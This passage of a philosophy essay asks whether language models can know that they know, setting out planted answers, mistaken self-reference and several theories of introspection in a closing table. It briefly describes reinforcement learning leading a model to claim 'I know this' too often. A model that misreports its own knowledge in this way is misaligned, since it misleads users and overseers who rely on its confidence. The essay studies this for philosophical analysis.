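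This seems to be a good objection to calling the temperature reports introspection, but it doesn't show that they can't be knowledge. A woman who recognizes herself in an old school photograph can know that she is in the back row, even though people can mistake someone else for themselves in photographs. If her identical twin went to the same school, she may not know it, because she could too easily have been looking at her sister.

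Such mix-ups are easy to create in a model because experimenters can write words directly into its side of a conversation, as Ji-An and colleagues did in an experiment that *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes. If a model concluded that it knew an answer because a planted answer was worded confidently, it would be judging someone else's answer. If it often makes this mistake, its judgments about its own answers may not be safe either.

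Training can cause a similar mistake. Recall models A and B, which each answered 1,000 questions. Suppose every right answer counts as known, and the developers accidentally train B on A's record, which B learns perfectly. B now says "I know this" about the 600 questions that A gets right. But B gets only 500 of those right, so these claims are true 83% of the time. B would sound just as sure that it was talking about itself as it would if it had been trained on its own record.

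*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives a reason to doubt that models ever use "I" to refer to themselves. They learn mostly from text that other people wrote, in which "I" refers to the writer. A model that continues a stranger's Reddit post beginning "When I try to examine my visual perception, I" has no reason to consult its own internal states. It may treat a chatbot's replies the same way, predicting the next line of a character. "I know this" might then express a belief about the character. Training on the model's own record would make those words a better guide to what the model knows, but it wouldn't settle whether the model took "I" to mean itself or the character.

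### A defence of machine introspection

Cappelen and Dever are much more optimistic in *Introspective Machines* (2024), arguing that language models may be able to introspect, perhaps even better than people can. They reject five objections: that training data offers models no direct route to self-knowledge, that what a model learned in training can't keep up with its changing states, that reinforcement learning distorts what models say about themselves, that models deny having inner experiences, and that they imitate language without understanding it. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they defend the broader claim that sophisticated models have beliefs, desires and knowledge.

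Some of the five objections are weaker against second-order knowledge than against other kinds of self-knowledge. What a model knows about capitals stays much the same until someone retrains it, whereas its temperature can change from one conversation to the next. A model's denials are poor evidence, as Gemini showed when it said that it had no temperature, and a claim to introspect is not enough on its own to justify trust. Ackerman, in *Introspection in LLMs*, suspects that sentences such as "I can't access my internal states" are rare in training data, so a model might seldom produce them even if they were true. He prefers tests like those for animals, in which the subject shows what it can detect by choosing an action.

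Distortion from reinforcement learning is a more serious problem, because a model that people reward for sounding sure may say "I know this" too often. But a reliabilist would see this as a reason to measure how accurate the model's verdicts are, and perhaps to retrain it, not to conclude that it could never know what it knows.

Cappelen and Dever suggest that models may become more reliable introspectors than people because they can develop more sophisticated theories of mind. This fits Carruthers and Cassam's view that people use a theory of mind to understand themselves. But better theories of mind should also help models understand one another. A model could therefore become very good at telling what it knows without having any advantage over an equally capable observer. Song and colleagues would deny that such a model was introspecting.

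The verdicts in the table are about the trained model, and assume that it has beliefs, understands what knowledge is and uses "I" to refer to itself.

| Position | Premise it rejects | Does the model know that it knows? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliabilism | 1 | Yes, when its verdict is true | The method is reliable for questions like these, the verdict isn't true by luck, and the model has no reason for doubt |
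| ISA theory | 1 | Yes, on the same terms | The model interprets evidence such as its own answer |
| Cassam's inferentialism | 1 | Possibly | The model has access to the evidence and is justified in its assumptions about what the evidence shows |
| Das and Salow's transparency view | 3, for models that follow KNOW | Not by following KNOW, if its verdicts depend on cues | To follow KNOW, it would have to base its verdict directly on something it knows |
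| Strict first-person view | None | No | The verdict would change if the model used a method that no observer could use |
| Song and colleagues | None, as they define introspection | No verdict on knowledge, but it isn't introspecting | It would have to beat every observer with the same or a smaller computing budget |
| Comșa and Shanahan | None, as they define introspection | No verdict on knowledge, but it may be introspecting | Its report must be accurate and linked causally to the state it describes |
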